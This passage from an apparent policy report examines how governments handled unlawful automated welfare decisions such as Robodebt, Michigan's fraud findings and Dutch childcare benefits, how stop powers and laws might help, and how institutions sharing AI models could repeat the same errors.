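| October 2022 | The two sides agree on US$20 million |
| January 2024 | A judge approves the settlement |

Michigan stopped the automated findings about four months after the first lawsuit, long before any court had ruled on them. It then took two years to review the old findings and more than eight to compensate a small share of the people accused. According to Carr, the settlement covered about 3,000 people, compared with some 40,000 wrongly accused. The settlement averaged nearly US$6,700 per person before lawyers' fees.

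The state had already refunded money it had wrongly taken, but many people spent those refunds on the lawyers who helped them appeal. A refund alone therefore left them worse off than if the agency had never accused them.

### Why law is slower than software

An appeal settles only one person's case. The tribunal members who rejected Robodebt's income averaging could cancel the debts in the cases they heard, but the department kept applying the method to everyone else.

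An agency can also end a test case by giving the claimant what they want. Masterton, a nurse, challenged a debt of about A$4,000. After she sued, the department recalculated it and found that she owed nothing, which left the court with no dispute to decide. Amato's debt was about A$2,750, and the department had taken her tax refund towards it. It dropped the debt, but her case survived, partly because she was claiming interest on the refund. The government then agreed to court orders declaring the demand invalid, so no judge had to rule on averaging in a contested hearing. The concession still ended the practice, because the government had made it in public and its senior lawyer had advised that averaging was unlawful.

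Settling with one claimant is often reasonable because it saves both sides the cost of a trial. But when the same rule has produced thousands of other decisions, the agency should have to record why it settled and whether that reason also applies to those decisions.

Time limits are another difficulty because they can start to run before people know anything is wrong. Bauserman's claim depended on a Michigan rule that gives people six months to notify the state that they intend to sue. The appeal court counted from the agency's decisions, which made the claimants too late, but the Supreme Court counted from when the state took their money. Under the appeal court's approach, a person like David Vela, whose notice went to an old address two years before the state began taking his pay, would have lost the right to sue before he learned of the accusation. Even under the Supreme Court's approach,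 people whose money the state had taken more than six months earlier were too late, which probably helps to explain why the settlement covered so few.

A class action avoids thousands of separate trials, but it adds other steps. Lawyers have to define the group, notify its members, negotiate for all of them at once and persuade a judge that the result is fair. The losing side can appeal at several points. The first Robodebt settlement came fairly quickly, 19 months after the class action began. The royal commission later uncovered evidence that the claimants had lacked, and they went back to court.

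Courts are slow partly because they hear both sides properly, and they should keep doing so. But an agency does not need a court's permission to stop using its own rule. If it treats the matter as urgent, it can get independent legal advice on the rule in days, and suspend the rule while it waits for a fuller answer.

### What happens when disputes outrun staff

Suppose 1,000 people a week dispute a decision, and the agency's correction capacity is 400 re-examinations a week. The backlog grows by 600 a week and reaches 15,600 after 26 weeks. If no new disputes arrive after that, staff need another 39 weeks to clear it. In general, if *a* disputes arrive each week, staff can handle *c*, and this continues for *t* weeks, then

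backlog = (*a* − *c*) × *t*

time to clear it = backlog ÷ *c*

| Change to the example | Backlog when disputes stop | Weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15,600 | 39 |
| Disputes stop after 8 weeks instead of 26 | 4,800 | 12 |
| Twice as many staff from the start | 5,200 | 6.5 |
| The agency settles 700 of the 1,000 weekly disputes in bulk | none | none |

The last row applies if seven in ten disputes concern the same faulty rule, so that one decision can settle all of those. That leaves 300 disputes a week for staff, who can handle 400. Hiring helps less than the table suggests, because experienced staff have to stop re-examining cases to train new colleagues.

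People keep objecting after an agency halts the rule, because some have only just received a letter or found a payslip. If 300 disputes a week still arrive after week 26, only 100 of the 400 weekly places are free for the backlog, and an agency that expected to clear it in nine months would need 156 weeks, or three years.

A backlog also makes mistakes more likely. Managers under pressure to clear it may tell staff to spend less time on each case, and staff may go back to applying the rule that caused the disputes. The agency should keep auditing a random sample of re-examined cases to check whether faster work is causing more errors.

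### Bulk cancellation or individual review

Cancelling debts in bulk is far faster than recalculating each one. On 29 May 2020 the Australian government promised to refund or cancel debts calculated from averaged income, and by 31 July it had repaid A$224 million to more than 145,000 people. That is about 16,000 people a week, not far below the rate at which the software had sent its letters. If officers had instead recalculated all 470,000 debts at 7.5 hours each, the lowest official estimate for an apportioned debt, the work would have taken 1,000 full-time staff about two years.

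Individual review should be more accurate than cancelling every debt, because it keeps the part that someone owes. How much that matters depends on how wrong the original decisions were. The acting Ombudsman's 2017 report gave before-and-after figures for seven of the people whose cases appear in earlier sections: Mr S, Ms H, Ms D, Mr J, Ms C, Ms G and Ms B. The department had demanded a total of A$20,689 from them, but they owed A$1,717, about 8 per cent of that. All seven had complained, so their errors were probably worse than most. For people like them, cancelling every debt would give up A$1,717 to remove A$18,972 of false debt.

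An agency can compare the money it would give up with the cost of finding out who owes what. Let *D* be the average debt, *s* the share of it that people really owe, and *v* the cost of reviewing one case. On money alone, bulk cancellation is better when

*s* × *D* < *v*

Robodebt's averaged debts came to about A$3,750 each. If staff time costs A$60 an hour and a review takes 7.5 hours, the cost of a review, *v*, is A$450, so bulk cancellation is cheaper as long as people owe less than 12 per cent of what the agency demanded. For a complex case that takes 30 hours, the threshold is 48 per cent. Counting the harm people suffer while they wait for a review strengthens the case for bulk cancellation.

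Australia's waiver of small debts follows the same reasoning. According to The Nightly's *Millions of Australians to receive compensation over unlawful Centrelink debt calculation*, the minister, Tanya Plibersek, said that recovering them would often cost more than people owed.

Michigan reviewed its fraud findings one at a time. If in August 2015 it had instead cancelled every finding that software had made alone, about 34,200 people would have been cleared up to two years sooner. It would also have cancelled about 6,000 findings that reviewers later upheld, though staff could have reopened the strongest of those with proper evidence. Individual review was easier to justify for findings in which staff had played some part, because reviewers reversed fewer than half of them.

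Individual review can also fail to establish the truth. It relies on payslips and memories that may no longer exist, and a reviewer may repeat the original mistake, as the officer who looked at Ms H's file did. People who keep good records or can afford a lawyer do better than others.

Bulk cancellation is unfair in a different way, because some people who really were overpaid keep the money, while others had to repay theirs after an ordinary investigation. The agency also has to refund people who have already paid, because cancelling only the outstanding debts would leave those who paid promptly worse off than those who ignored the letters.

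A sensible compromise is to cancel every decision that rests on the faulty rule alone and let staff reopen a case if they have independent evidence of a debt. The burden of proof then returns to the agency, and people who owe nothing don't have to do anything.

### The Dutch childcare benefits recovery

The Netherlands is still repairing the harm from a childcare benefits scandal, largely case by case. For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters or demanded back a whole year's benefit over small mistakes, such as a missing signature. Many families owed tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Unprecedented Injustice* (2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law.

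That December the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wronged. This payment was meant to be quick. Staff would briefly check whether a parent qualified, then reconstruct the whole file to work out whether €30,000 was enough. Parents who thought they had lost more could take a further claim to a separate committee.

About 69,000 parents had applied when registration closed at the end of 2023, and by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 as victims. For each full assessment, staff had to piece together years of decisions, payments and letters, often from incomplete records. They missed legal deadlines, and parents went to court to force a decision, which took up more staff time. The government had set aside around €500 million in 2020 but later estimated the cost at several billion.

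Paying €30,000 to the other 29,000 or so applicants as well would have cost about €870 million, and an offer with no check would have attracted many more applications. The Dutch experience therefore does not show that an agency should pay everyone who asks. It shows that a fixed payment saves little staff time if every recipient then has a right to a full reconstruction of their case. The Dutch authorities could have offered a higher fixed sum to parents willing to accept it as final, and kept the detailed work for those with the heaviest losses.

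Many of those losses were hard to price anyway. Some parents had lost a job, a home or a marriage, and even with perfect records, no one could establish how much of that the tax authority had caused.

### Australia's paused jobseeker cancellations

Australia had a chance to apply the lessons of Robodebt when officials discovered that software had been unlawfully cancelling jobseekers' payments. People who repeatedly miss appointments or other obligations can lose four weeks' income support and have to apply again. Until April 2022, the law required the government to cancel the payment of someone who had no reasonable excuse. Parliament then made cancellation discretionary, so staff had to consider each person's circumstances.

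The software stayed the same. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) explains that staff still decided whether a person had a reasonable excuse, and the system cancelled the payment once they recorded that there was none. Both agencies had believed the new wording merely described what they already did. Quality checks missed the fault because staff and software were following the agencies' policy, which was itself wrong.

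Outside lawyers noticed the problem in September 2023 while advising on something else. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) took almost six weeks to seek formal advice, received a draft in March 2024 and paused these cancellations on 4 July 2024. The problem had gone unnoticed for about 17 months, and the department took almost ten more to act. The Commonwealth Ombudsman thought it unclear whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations in September 2023, but considered that it knew enough to do so by March 2024.

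An early pause would have cost the public very little, while the people whose payments were being cancelled were losing their only income. The system made 985 unlawful cancellations in 27 months. If they were spread evenly, about 350 came after the lawyers' warning. The department later paid people an average of about A$1,440 each in compensation, so stopping at once would have cost around A$500,000, even if all of those 350 cancellations had turned out to be justified.

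The halt was incomplete. Another 45 people lost their payments automatically after 4 July, under a separate provision that DEWR did not pause until late September. In February 2025 Services Australia was still sending letters warning people of cancellations that could no longer happen. An agency that halts a process needs to check every other process that can lead to the same outcome, and every letter that mentions that outcome.

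DEWR did not announce the pause until February 2025 and did not write to the people affected until that June. It then reviewed each case to decide whether the person would have lost the payment even under a lawful decision. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025), by 1 December the department had recommended compensation for 651 of the 964 people and had paid 604 of them a total of about A$873,000. Of the 313 it turned down, only 54 sent more information to challenge the result.

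The Commonwealth Ombudsman judged this approach unfair. Because of the department's mistake, people had to produce evidence about events up to three years old. DEWR's first letter did not tell them when the cancellation had happened. Anyone with further losses, such as the cost of borrowing money, had to make a separate claim. Nearly a quarter of those affected had a recorded vulnerability, such as mental illness or homelessness, which makes paperwork harder.

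The department argued that compensation should follow actual loss, and some of the 313 may have lost nothing they were entitled to. But the individual reviews may have saved little or no money. Paying all 313 the same average amount would have cost about A$450,000, or A$470 for each of the 964 cases, which is enough for roughly eight hours of staff time per case at A$60 an hour.

A larger group may still be waiting. The Commonwealth Ombudsman cites a Guardian article about an analysis that put the number of Australians with illegally cancelled payments at more than 300,000, most of them outside the group of 964. No official count has confirmed that figure. If it is even roughly right, reviewing every file individually would be a far larger task.

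For this wider group, DEWR is using its own records to identify people who are likely to qualify. It began inviting them to claim in October 2026, in batches so that it can keep up with the replies. DEWR's *Compensation for cancellation of income support payments under the Targeted Compliance Framework* says that people can also claim for non-financial loss, which answers one of the Ombudsman's criticisms. DEWR's *Principles of compensation* promises a simple process that trusts claimants. But people still have to make a claim, and the low registration for the Robodebt settlement suggests that many will not. The department could pay people automatically where its records already show that they lost four weeks' income and had no job or other benefit at the time.

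DEWR has been more careful about restarting than the Robodebt department was in 2017. In *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration*, Duggan, DEWR's head, made each restart depend on tests showing that decisions and software would comply with the law. He gave almost three months' notice of the first two changes, which took effect on 26 October 2026. The changes allow DEWR to suspend payments when someone refuses work and to cancel them when someone fails to get back in touch within four weeks. Cancellations for repeated failures, where the original fault lay, remain paused until early 2027 while DEWR arranges for a person to consider each jobseeker's circumstances first.

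## Giving someone the power and duty to stop

A bad practice carried out by staff ends when they stop doing it, but software continues until someone intervenes. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* cites the royal commission's finding that, once programmers had coded Robodebt's rules, the system stayed in place until a person changed the rules.

Officials had doubted income averaging before the software existed, and some put their doubts in writing. But nobody had a duty to stop the scheme, and the people who first saw the legal problem worked in a different department from those who ran it.

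### The advice that never reached Cabinet

The Department of Human Services paid benefits, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy and law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission traces what each department knew before the launch. On 7 November 2014 David Mason, a policy official at Social Services, advised colleagues that averaging "does not accord with legislation", under which earnings were assessed fortnight by fortnight. He could not see how the government would defend such debts in a tribunal, especially when it had the power to ask employers for the real figures. Formal legal advice, one sentence long, followed on 18 December. It said that a debt based on averaging might not be consistent with the law, but nobody told Human Services this before Christmas.

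Meanwhile, Human Services staff had filled in a checklist for their draft proposal. They ticked "yes" to whether someone had assessed the legal risk and "no" to whether the plan needed legislation. The investigation found no evidence that they had consulted any of their department's lawyers about the draft. In January they asked a lawyer three questions about the new online process, but not whether averaging was lawful.

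Social Services objected in writing on 20 January 2015. In late February one of its most senior officials, Serena Wilson, insisted that the way income was calculated could not change without legislation. On 27 February Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal, told Social Services officials that the revised plan would not use averaging. He then deleted the references to averaging and added that the new approach would not change how income was assessed. The plan still relied on averaging when people did not reply. A Cabinet committee, which had not seen the legal advice, approved it on 25 March as one of 51 proposals from the social services portfolio.

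By then several Social Services officials knew that averaging was still in the plan. They seem to have accepted, or stopped resisting, the argument that it was lawful as long as people could dispute the figures first. The investigation could not establish exactly who had been persuaded, or when.

### Two findings of corruption out of six

In February 2017 the Ombudsman's office asked Social Services for its legal advice on averaging. The department left the 2014 advice out of its first reply. Its second reply, which Wilson approved, wrongly said that Human Services had changed the proposal in response to the department's concerns. In April the Ombudsman concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with the law, and the demands continued for another two and a half years.

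The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Withnell had intentionally misled Social Services officials in 2015 and that Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. Both contested the findings. The Commission found that the other four had not engaged in corrupt conduct: Catherine Halbert, a senior Social Services official; Annette Musolino, the chief lawyer at Human Services; Kathryn Campbell, who headed Human Services; and Scott Morrison, the social services minister in 2015. The Commission made its findings on the balance of probabilities. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence to prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt.

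Dishonesty explains only part of what happened. The investigation also blamed a rushed timetable, staff who did not know social security law, and a senior official's pressure to deliver the scheme within its early cost estimates. It thought competent independent legal advice would very probably have stopped Cabinet from approving the scheme without a change in the law.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme had already recommended changes to the budget process, and the government says it has made most of them. Departments must now say whether a proposal needs legislation and attach any legal advice on that question. This would have put the December 2014 advice in front of Cabinet. But the commission's recommendation covers only advice that already exists, so a department that never seeks advice has nothing to attach. The anti-corruption report suggests a stricter rule, under which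 no such proposal could reach Cabinet without a written independent opinion that it is lawful.

### How a budget makes stopping look expensive

Once a government counts a scheme's savings in its budget, it plans other spending around them. Anyone who then stops the scheme leaves a gap that someone has to fill or explain. The January 2015 brief said Robodebt's estimated A$1.2 billion in savings would more than cover the cost of all the brief's other proposals.

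A$1.2 billion spread evenly over four years is A$300 million a year, so a 13-week pause would appear as a loss of about A$75 million. Suppose half of that would have come from false debts. If the scheme continues, the government will have to refund A$37.5 million and pay staff to trace the people affected. Neither cost appears in the accounts until someone admits the fault. An official who stops the scheme has to explain a A$75 million loss straight away, while one who lets it run may leave the refunds to a successor.

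The estimate also made it harder for officials to drop the faulty method. Withnell agreed under questioning that the costings assumed automatic averaging for everyone who did not reply. Without it, staff would have had to investigate far more cases, and the department would have had to reopen figures it had already submitted.

A finance ministry can reduce this pressure by counting only the savings that a sampled audit has confirmed, and by setting money aside for refunds from the start. It also needs to see the assumptions behind a department's savings estimate, which the royal commission recommended that departments provide. If the finance department had known that averaging raised debts by 13.06 per cent in the early desk analysis, it could have asked whether people owed the extra money.

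### What a working stop power needs

An agency should name one official who can halt new decisions and debt collection. It should also name a deputy, because that official may be on leave in a crisis, as the head of the Robodebt department was.

Staff who handle individual cases cannot fill this role, and sometimes cannot correct even a single result. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* describes an automated tool that sets the level of home-care support for older Australians. For most of a year, staff could not override its results even when they believed them wrong. After complaints, an Ombudsman investigation and a revolt in the Senate, the government allowed changes to results that were "clearly incorrect". That helps people whose results are obviously wrong, but the tool keeps running for everyone else.

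The official with the power to stop needs direct access to audit results, appeals and legal advice. A summary from the project team is not enough, as the Ombudsman found in 2017. The government says it has since carried out the royal commission's recommendations to strengthen the Ombudsman's power to obtain information and to require agencies to help with investigations.

The official's budget and promotion should not depend on the savings target. This is hard to arrange inside an agency, where everyone ultimately reports to the same person. An outside body is more independent but slower to notice a problem. An agency could let an insider halt the system immediately and require an outsider's agreement before it restarts.

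Even a well-placed official may hesitate, so some warnings should halt the system by default. These could include a failed audit, a tribunal ruling against the method, or written advice from a government lawyer that the method may be unlawful. The head of the agency could keep the system running only by signing a statement of reasons within two weeks. Some halts would prove unnecessary. But this rule would have stopped the unlawful cancellation of jobseekers' payments by mid-October 2023, unless the head of the department had signed such a statement. The cancellations continued until July 2024.

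The statement should name the advice the agency considered and explain why it no longer applies. In 2015 this requirement would have forced someone at Social Services to answer the December advice or admit that nobody could. Restarts also need a public record. *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot* (Brookes, 2026) reports that the employment department cited IT changes, guidance and training when it confirmed that it would resume some jobseeker penalties in October 2026. Advocates replied that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions. Publishing the test results would help settle that argument.

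### What the law required in late 2026

The rules that require testing and a halt apply to AI and generally exclude software that only follows rules written by people. Robodebt used software of this kind, so those requirements would not have covered it. The rules that do cover such software mostly require explanations or a chance to ask for human review.

| Rule | Testing before use | Monitoring | Human decision | Halt | Covers simple rule systems |
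|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia: privacy disclosure, from 10 December 2026 | no | no | no | no | yes |
| US: federal guidance on high-impact AI | yes | yes | human oversight, with appeals where appropriate | yes, if the system does not meet the minimum standards | no |
| EU: data protection law | risk assessment in many cases | no specific duty | usually a right to human review | a regulator can order one | yes |
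| EU: AI Act, from 2 December 2027 for benefits | yes | yes | human oversight | yes, if the agency has reason to think the system poses a risk | no |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | risk assessment in many cases | no specific duty | a right to human review | a regulator can order one | yes |

Australia has moved slowly. The royal commission recommended that the government consider a single legal framework for automated decisions, with clear routes to review and published business rules (recommendation 17.1), and a body to monitor and audit those decisions (recommendation 17.2). The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) accepted both, but committed the government only to developing the framework and considering the body. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) says that a public consultation ended in January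 2025. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports that the government later gave the Attorney-General the job of developing the framework. There was still no date for a draft in November 2026, according to the Vietnamese news agency TTXVN's *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*.

In September 2026 Kate Chaney, an independent MP, introduced a bill that would require human oversight of high-risk automated decisions and let staff override them. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to an article on her website (Kate Chaney MP, 2026).

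In recommendation 20.1, the royal commission asked Services Australia to tell senior officials about important tribunal rulings. The government accepted all the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, but its February 2026 progress report to the anti-corruption investigators did not cover this one. Even if Services Australia follows it fully, senior officials will not have to act on the rulings they are told about.

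For new laws, the Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026) says that software needs express legal authority to make an administrative decision, and warns that automation can produce many inaccurate decisions in a short time. But legal authority does not make the software's rule correct. Even if Parliament allowed a computer to calculate debts, programmers could still instruct it to average income.

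The US guidance is M-25-21, an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office. It covers AI that is a main basis for decisions with serious effects, such as whether someone can get a federal benefit. Agencies had a year to meet its minimum standards and must stop using systems that fall short, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum would not have covered MiDAS, both because a Michigan state agency ran it and because the software followed fixed rules.

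EU data protection law restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly serious effects. A benefit agency can still automate such decisions if national law allows it and includes suitable safeguards. The AI Act adds further duties for AI that public bodies use to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

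The UK's 2025 law makes it easier to leave decisions to software, except where they rely on sensitive data such as health records. People must be able to learn about a decision, comment on it, contest it and ask for a person to intervene. These safeguards apply only where no person was meaningfully involved in the decision. HMRC could argue that the safeguards did not cover the Child Benefit suspensions of 2025, because its staff had decided to stop each payment.

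### The case against more duties

Businesses and some officials worry that such rules will slow down useful automation. The Australian technology industry group AIIA (2025) argues that automated decisions could make public services much more efficient and accurate, though it also supports clear legal rules. Chaney herself says that good automation handles routine cases faster and more consistently than people can, which gives staff more time for difficult ones. A long approval process also harms people if it keeps them waiting for benefits they are entitled to.

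Broad rules can also create a lot of paperwork. Australia's new privacy rule requires organisations to say in their privacy policies when a computer program makes or strongly shapes a significant decision about someone. The Legal 500's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM)* (2026) warns that such programs may include ordinary spreadsheets with formulas. If an agency had 500 such tools and each took ten hours to document, the work would occupy three people for a year and would not itself correct any decisions.

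Past failures support part of this argument. Robodebt's checklist recorded that someone had assessed the legal risk. HMRC ran the pilot that the law required, then changed the process. Australian law already required a person to consider each jobseeker's circumstances, but the software cancelled payments without that step. The harm happened even though officials completed the forms or believed they were following the law.

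These examples are good reason to doubt forms and general promises of oversight. They are weaker evidence against a duty to stop, because none of the systems halted by default when someone raised a warning. Such a duty also adds little work while a system is working well. Governments could limit the strictest duties to systems that take money or benefits from large numbers of people, including systems that use only simple rules. A spreadsheet that helps one officer check a claim would need much lighter duties, and software that only approves first payments could start sooner as long as someone audited its results.

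## Whether institutions sharing an AI model would make the same mistake

Robodebt's averaging error stayed inside one programme because only that programme used the software. But a benefits agency, an insurer, a bank and an employer could all use the same language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to read documents and recommend decisions. If the model tended to misread irregular earnings, all four might make that mistake, and a cap or audit at one would not protect people at the others.

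In tests, language models make the same mistakes far more often than they would by chance, even when different companies built them. Much less is known about real decisions. The best evidence comes from hiring, where one vendor's systems rejected the same people more often than independent systems would have, but far less often than a single shared model would have.

### Four ways to share a mistake

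| What the institutions share | How the mistake spreads | Does changing the model help? |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | its weakness appears wherever institutions use it on similar cases | yes, if the new model lacks the weakness |
| Different models with similar training | the models learn the same wrong answer from overlapping text | only partly |
| A vendor's instructions or software | the vendor gives every client the same faulty rule | usually not |
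| Faulty data about a person | every institution reads the same wrong record | usually not |

The last two routes don't require AI. CrowdStrike's faulty update crashed computers in unrelated organisations because one supplier had sent them all the same file. In Australia, Ms H's tax record wrongly showed her working for a business all year. If a bank and a housing agency had relied on that record, both could have overestimated her income, even if they used different software.

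### The origin of algorithmic monoculture

When many decision-makers rely on one algorithm, researchers call it algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with planting a single crop that one disease can destroy. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that monoculture can do harm even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own recruiter or a shared algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

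For example, suppose three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to either firm, and a ranking is either correct or exactly backwards. Each recruiter is right 70 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and the algorithm is right 80 per cent of the time. If both firms use recruiters, they miss the best candidate only when both recruiters are wrong, which happens 9 per cent of the time. If both use the algorithm, they miss the best candidate 20 per cent of the time. The two people hired are worth a combined 10.26 on average with recruiters and 10 with the algorithm.

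Each firm still has a reason to switch. If its rival uses a recruiter, switching to the algorithm raises a firm's average result from 5.13 to 5.82. If its rival uses the algorithm, switching raises it from 4.82 to 5. So both firms switch and end up with 5 each instead of 5.13. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions on how the rankings behave, there is some algorithm more accurate than the recruiters that leaves both firms worse off in this way, however good the recruiters are. A much better algorithm would still be worth sharing, since at 90 per cent accuracy the two firms' total in this example would be 11.

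The result depends on firms competing for the same people. Benefit agencies don't compete for claimants, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, proposed a way to measure what shared algorithms do to individuals:

repeated failure = share of people failed by every institution ÷ the product of the institutions' failure rates

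Suppose three institutions each wrongly refuse 10 per cent of the same 100,000 people. If their mistakes are independent, about 100 people will be refused by all three. If 1,000 people are refused by all three, the measure is 1,000 divided by 100, or 10. If the institutions make exactly the same mistakes, they all refuse the same 10,000 people and the measure is 100.

The 2022 experiments tested whether shared components raise this number. Models trained on the same credit or census records usually failed the same people more often than models trained on different records from the same source. The two groups had almost identical overall error rates, so checking accuracy alone would have missed the difference. Building on a shared general-purpose model had mixed effects. In a test with photographs, systems built this way were less likely to fail on the same images than systems trained from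 scratch.

### People rejected for every job

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) examined real recommendations from pymetrics, a company that screens job applicants through online games. The data covered about 3.4 million applicants and 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on how at least 50 current employees played the games. On average, the models did not recommend 41.8 per cent of applications, and employers were unlikely to consider those further.

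Among people who applied for four positions, the models rejected 10 per cent for all four, and among those who applied for ten, they rejected 4 per cent for all ten. If each position had independently rejected 41.8 per cent of applicants, about 3 per cent and 0.02 per cent would have been rejected for every position. This comparison is rough because rejection rates varied between positions, but the observed rates also exceeded a baseline that used each position's own rate. If one model had made the same decision about each applicant for all ten positions, about 42 per cent would have been rejected for all ten.

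The researchers found 42 models that more than one company used, but very few applicants encountered the same model at two employers. Most of the repeated rejection therefore probably came from separate models that pymetrics had built in a similar way. Pymetrics also kept each person's game results for 330 days and reused them for later applications, so one bad session could affect a person's applications throughout that period.

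Bommasani and colleagues compared this with an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. There, applicants were rejected by every employer about as often as would be expected if employers decided independently. But the experimenters had made the applicants about equally attractive. Real applicants differ in ability, so even employers who decide independently will sometimes reject the same people for good reason. The 2026 study had no separate measure of ability, so it can't show how many of the repeated rejections were mistakes.

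### How often language models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to multiple-choice questions. On a question with four options, two models that each pick a wrong answer at random will match one time in three. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions of this kind, pairs that were both wrong gave the same answer 60 per cent of the time. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, most with ten options, they matched 42 per cent of the time, compared with 12.7 per cent expected by chance. Models from the same company matched more often, but models from different companies also shared many errors.

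Later studies found similar patterns in forecasts (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*, 2026), legal knowledge (*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, 2026), and rough estimates of quantities (*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, 2026).

| Task | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 568 forecasting questions | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | errors correlated at 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people |
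| Colombian law | 15 | models that were wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time |
| Estimating quantities | 15 small models | errors correlated at about 0.65 once extreme values had less influence |

A vote among models may therefore help less than it seems. On the Colombian questions, the majority answer of the 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. For 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer. Shared errors explain part of the gap, but a simple vote also lets several weak models outvote a strong one.

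Some wrong answers are tempting, so two models can agree on them more often than random choice would predict. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, built a stricter baseline for 38 models and ten sets of questions. For each pair of models, they used the other models' mistakes to estimate how strongly each question drew models towards the same wrong answer. They then scored the pair on a scale where 0 means no more shared error than this baseline predicts and 1 means the most possible. The pairs with the most similar writing patterns averaged about 0.17, and the least similar pairs about 0.09. Some of this agreement may still reflect questions that are hard for every model.

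The stricter baseline helps an agency find a second model with different weaknesses, but the raw agreement matters more to the person affected. If a wrong answer is so plausible that nearly every model gives it, a claimant will receive the same wrong decision almost everywhere, even though no two models are unusually alike.

### Do better models agree more?

Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answer, even after accounting for shared companies and designs. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) used a different measure and also found that mistakes became more similar as models became more capable. Its measure adjusts for accuracy, because good models often agree simply by being right. For example, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right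 on 81 per cent of questions. Both studies are from 2025, so they don't show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models of 2026.

More accurate models can share a larger proportion of their mistakes while making fewer shared mistakes in total. Suppose two older models each get 300 of 1,000 cases wrong and make the same mistake in 75 of those cases, while two newer models each get 50 wrong and make the same mistake in 32. The number of shared mistakes falls by more than half, but an agency that used one model to check the other would miss 64 per cent of the first model's mistakes, up from 25 per cent.

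### From test questions to institutions

Researchers give every model the same question, but institutions apply different laws, so the same tendency in a model can cause errors at one institution and not at another. Suppose a model tends to spread annual income evenly over the year. A programme that assesses people on annual income could use it safely, but one that assesses each fortnight would create false debts, as Robodebt did. Local instructions and documents can also correct a model's tendencies.

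Shared instructions can make a model's errors occur together. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found no detectable link between one model's errors on different questions when it drew each answer independently. A link appeared when every question came with the same worked examples, or when the software used the same random seed, the number that sets its random choices. A vendor that gives all its clients the same examples might therefore link errors that would otherwise be independent. Ali also found that the largest pattern across 24 models, apart from general ability, was a preference for certain answer letters, which came mainly from one small model. Errors from such a preference can inflate a test result but have no equivalent in a benefit decision.

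A model can also give different answers to the same question. If it misjudges a certain kind of case 30 per cent of the time at random, three agencies using it will all misjudge the same person only 2.7 per cent of the time. But if it always misjudges the same 30 per cent of people, all three agencies will misjudge them. The study of rough estimates found both kinds of error. Differences between runs of one model were almost unrelated, so asking again reduces that part of the error. Each model also had an average error on each question, which asking again does not reduce and which other models tended to share.

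Applicants are less likely to be rejected by every employer if the employers use different models. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that used language models to rank applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 employers all use one model, the same 75 per cent of applicants get no interview from any of them. With a varied mix of models, about 20 per cent got none. Random rankings would leave 0.3 per cent without an interview. Some of the 20 per cent were probably unsuitable for the job, so the simulation does not show how many people the models wrongly excluded.

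### When repeated rejection does more harm

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the danger of sharing an algorithm is often exaggerated. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. Sharing changes who those ten are, and it may even make bias easier to find, since there is only one algorithm to examine. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) uses a mathematical model of hiring and also concludes that sharing an algorithm does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare in that kind of market.

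Hedden and Raghavan accept that their argument changes when institutions approve everyone above a fixed score. Benefits usually work in a similar way, as do many loans and insurance policies, because everyone who meets the conditions qualifies. Suppose 1,000 eligible people apply to three insurers, and each insurer wrongly refuses 10 per cent, making 300 wrong refusals. If the insurers' mistakes are independent, about 271 people receive at least one refusal, but only about one person is refused by all three. If the insurers make identical mistakes, 100 people are refused by all three.

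Someone refused unemployment benefit usually can't apply to another agency. If several states shared a faulty system, each claimant might encounter it only once, but it would affect people in all those states at the same time. A regulator that counted only the people rejected by every agency would miss this, so it would also need to compare how different agencies treat similar cases.

### A few vendors with many clients

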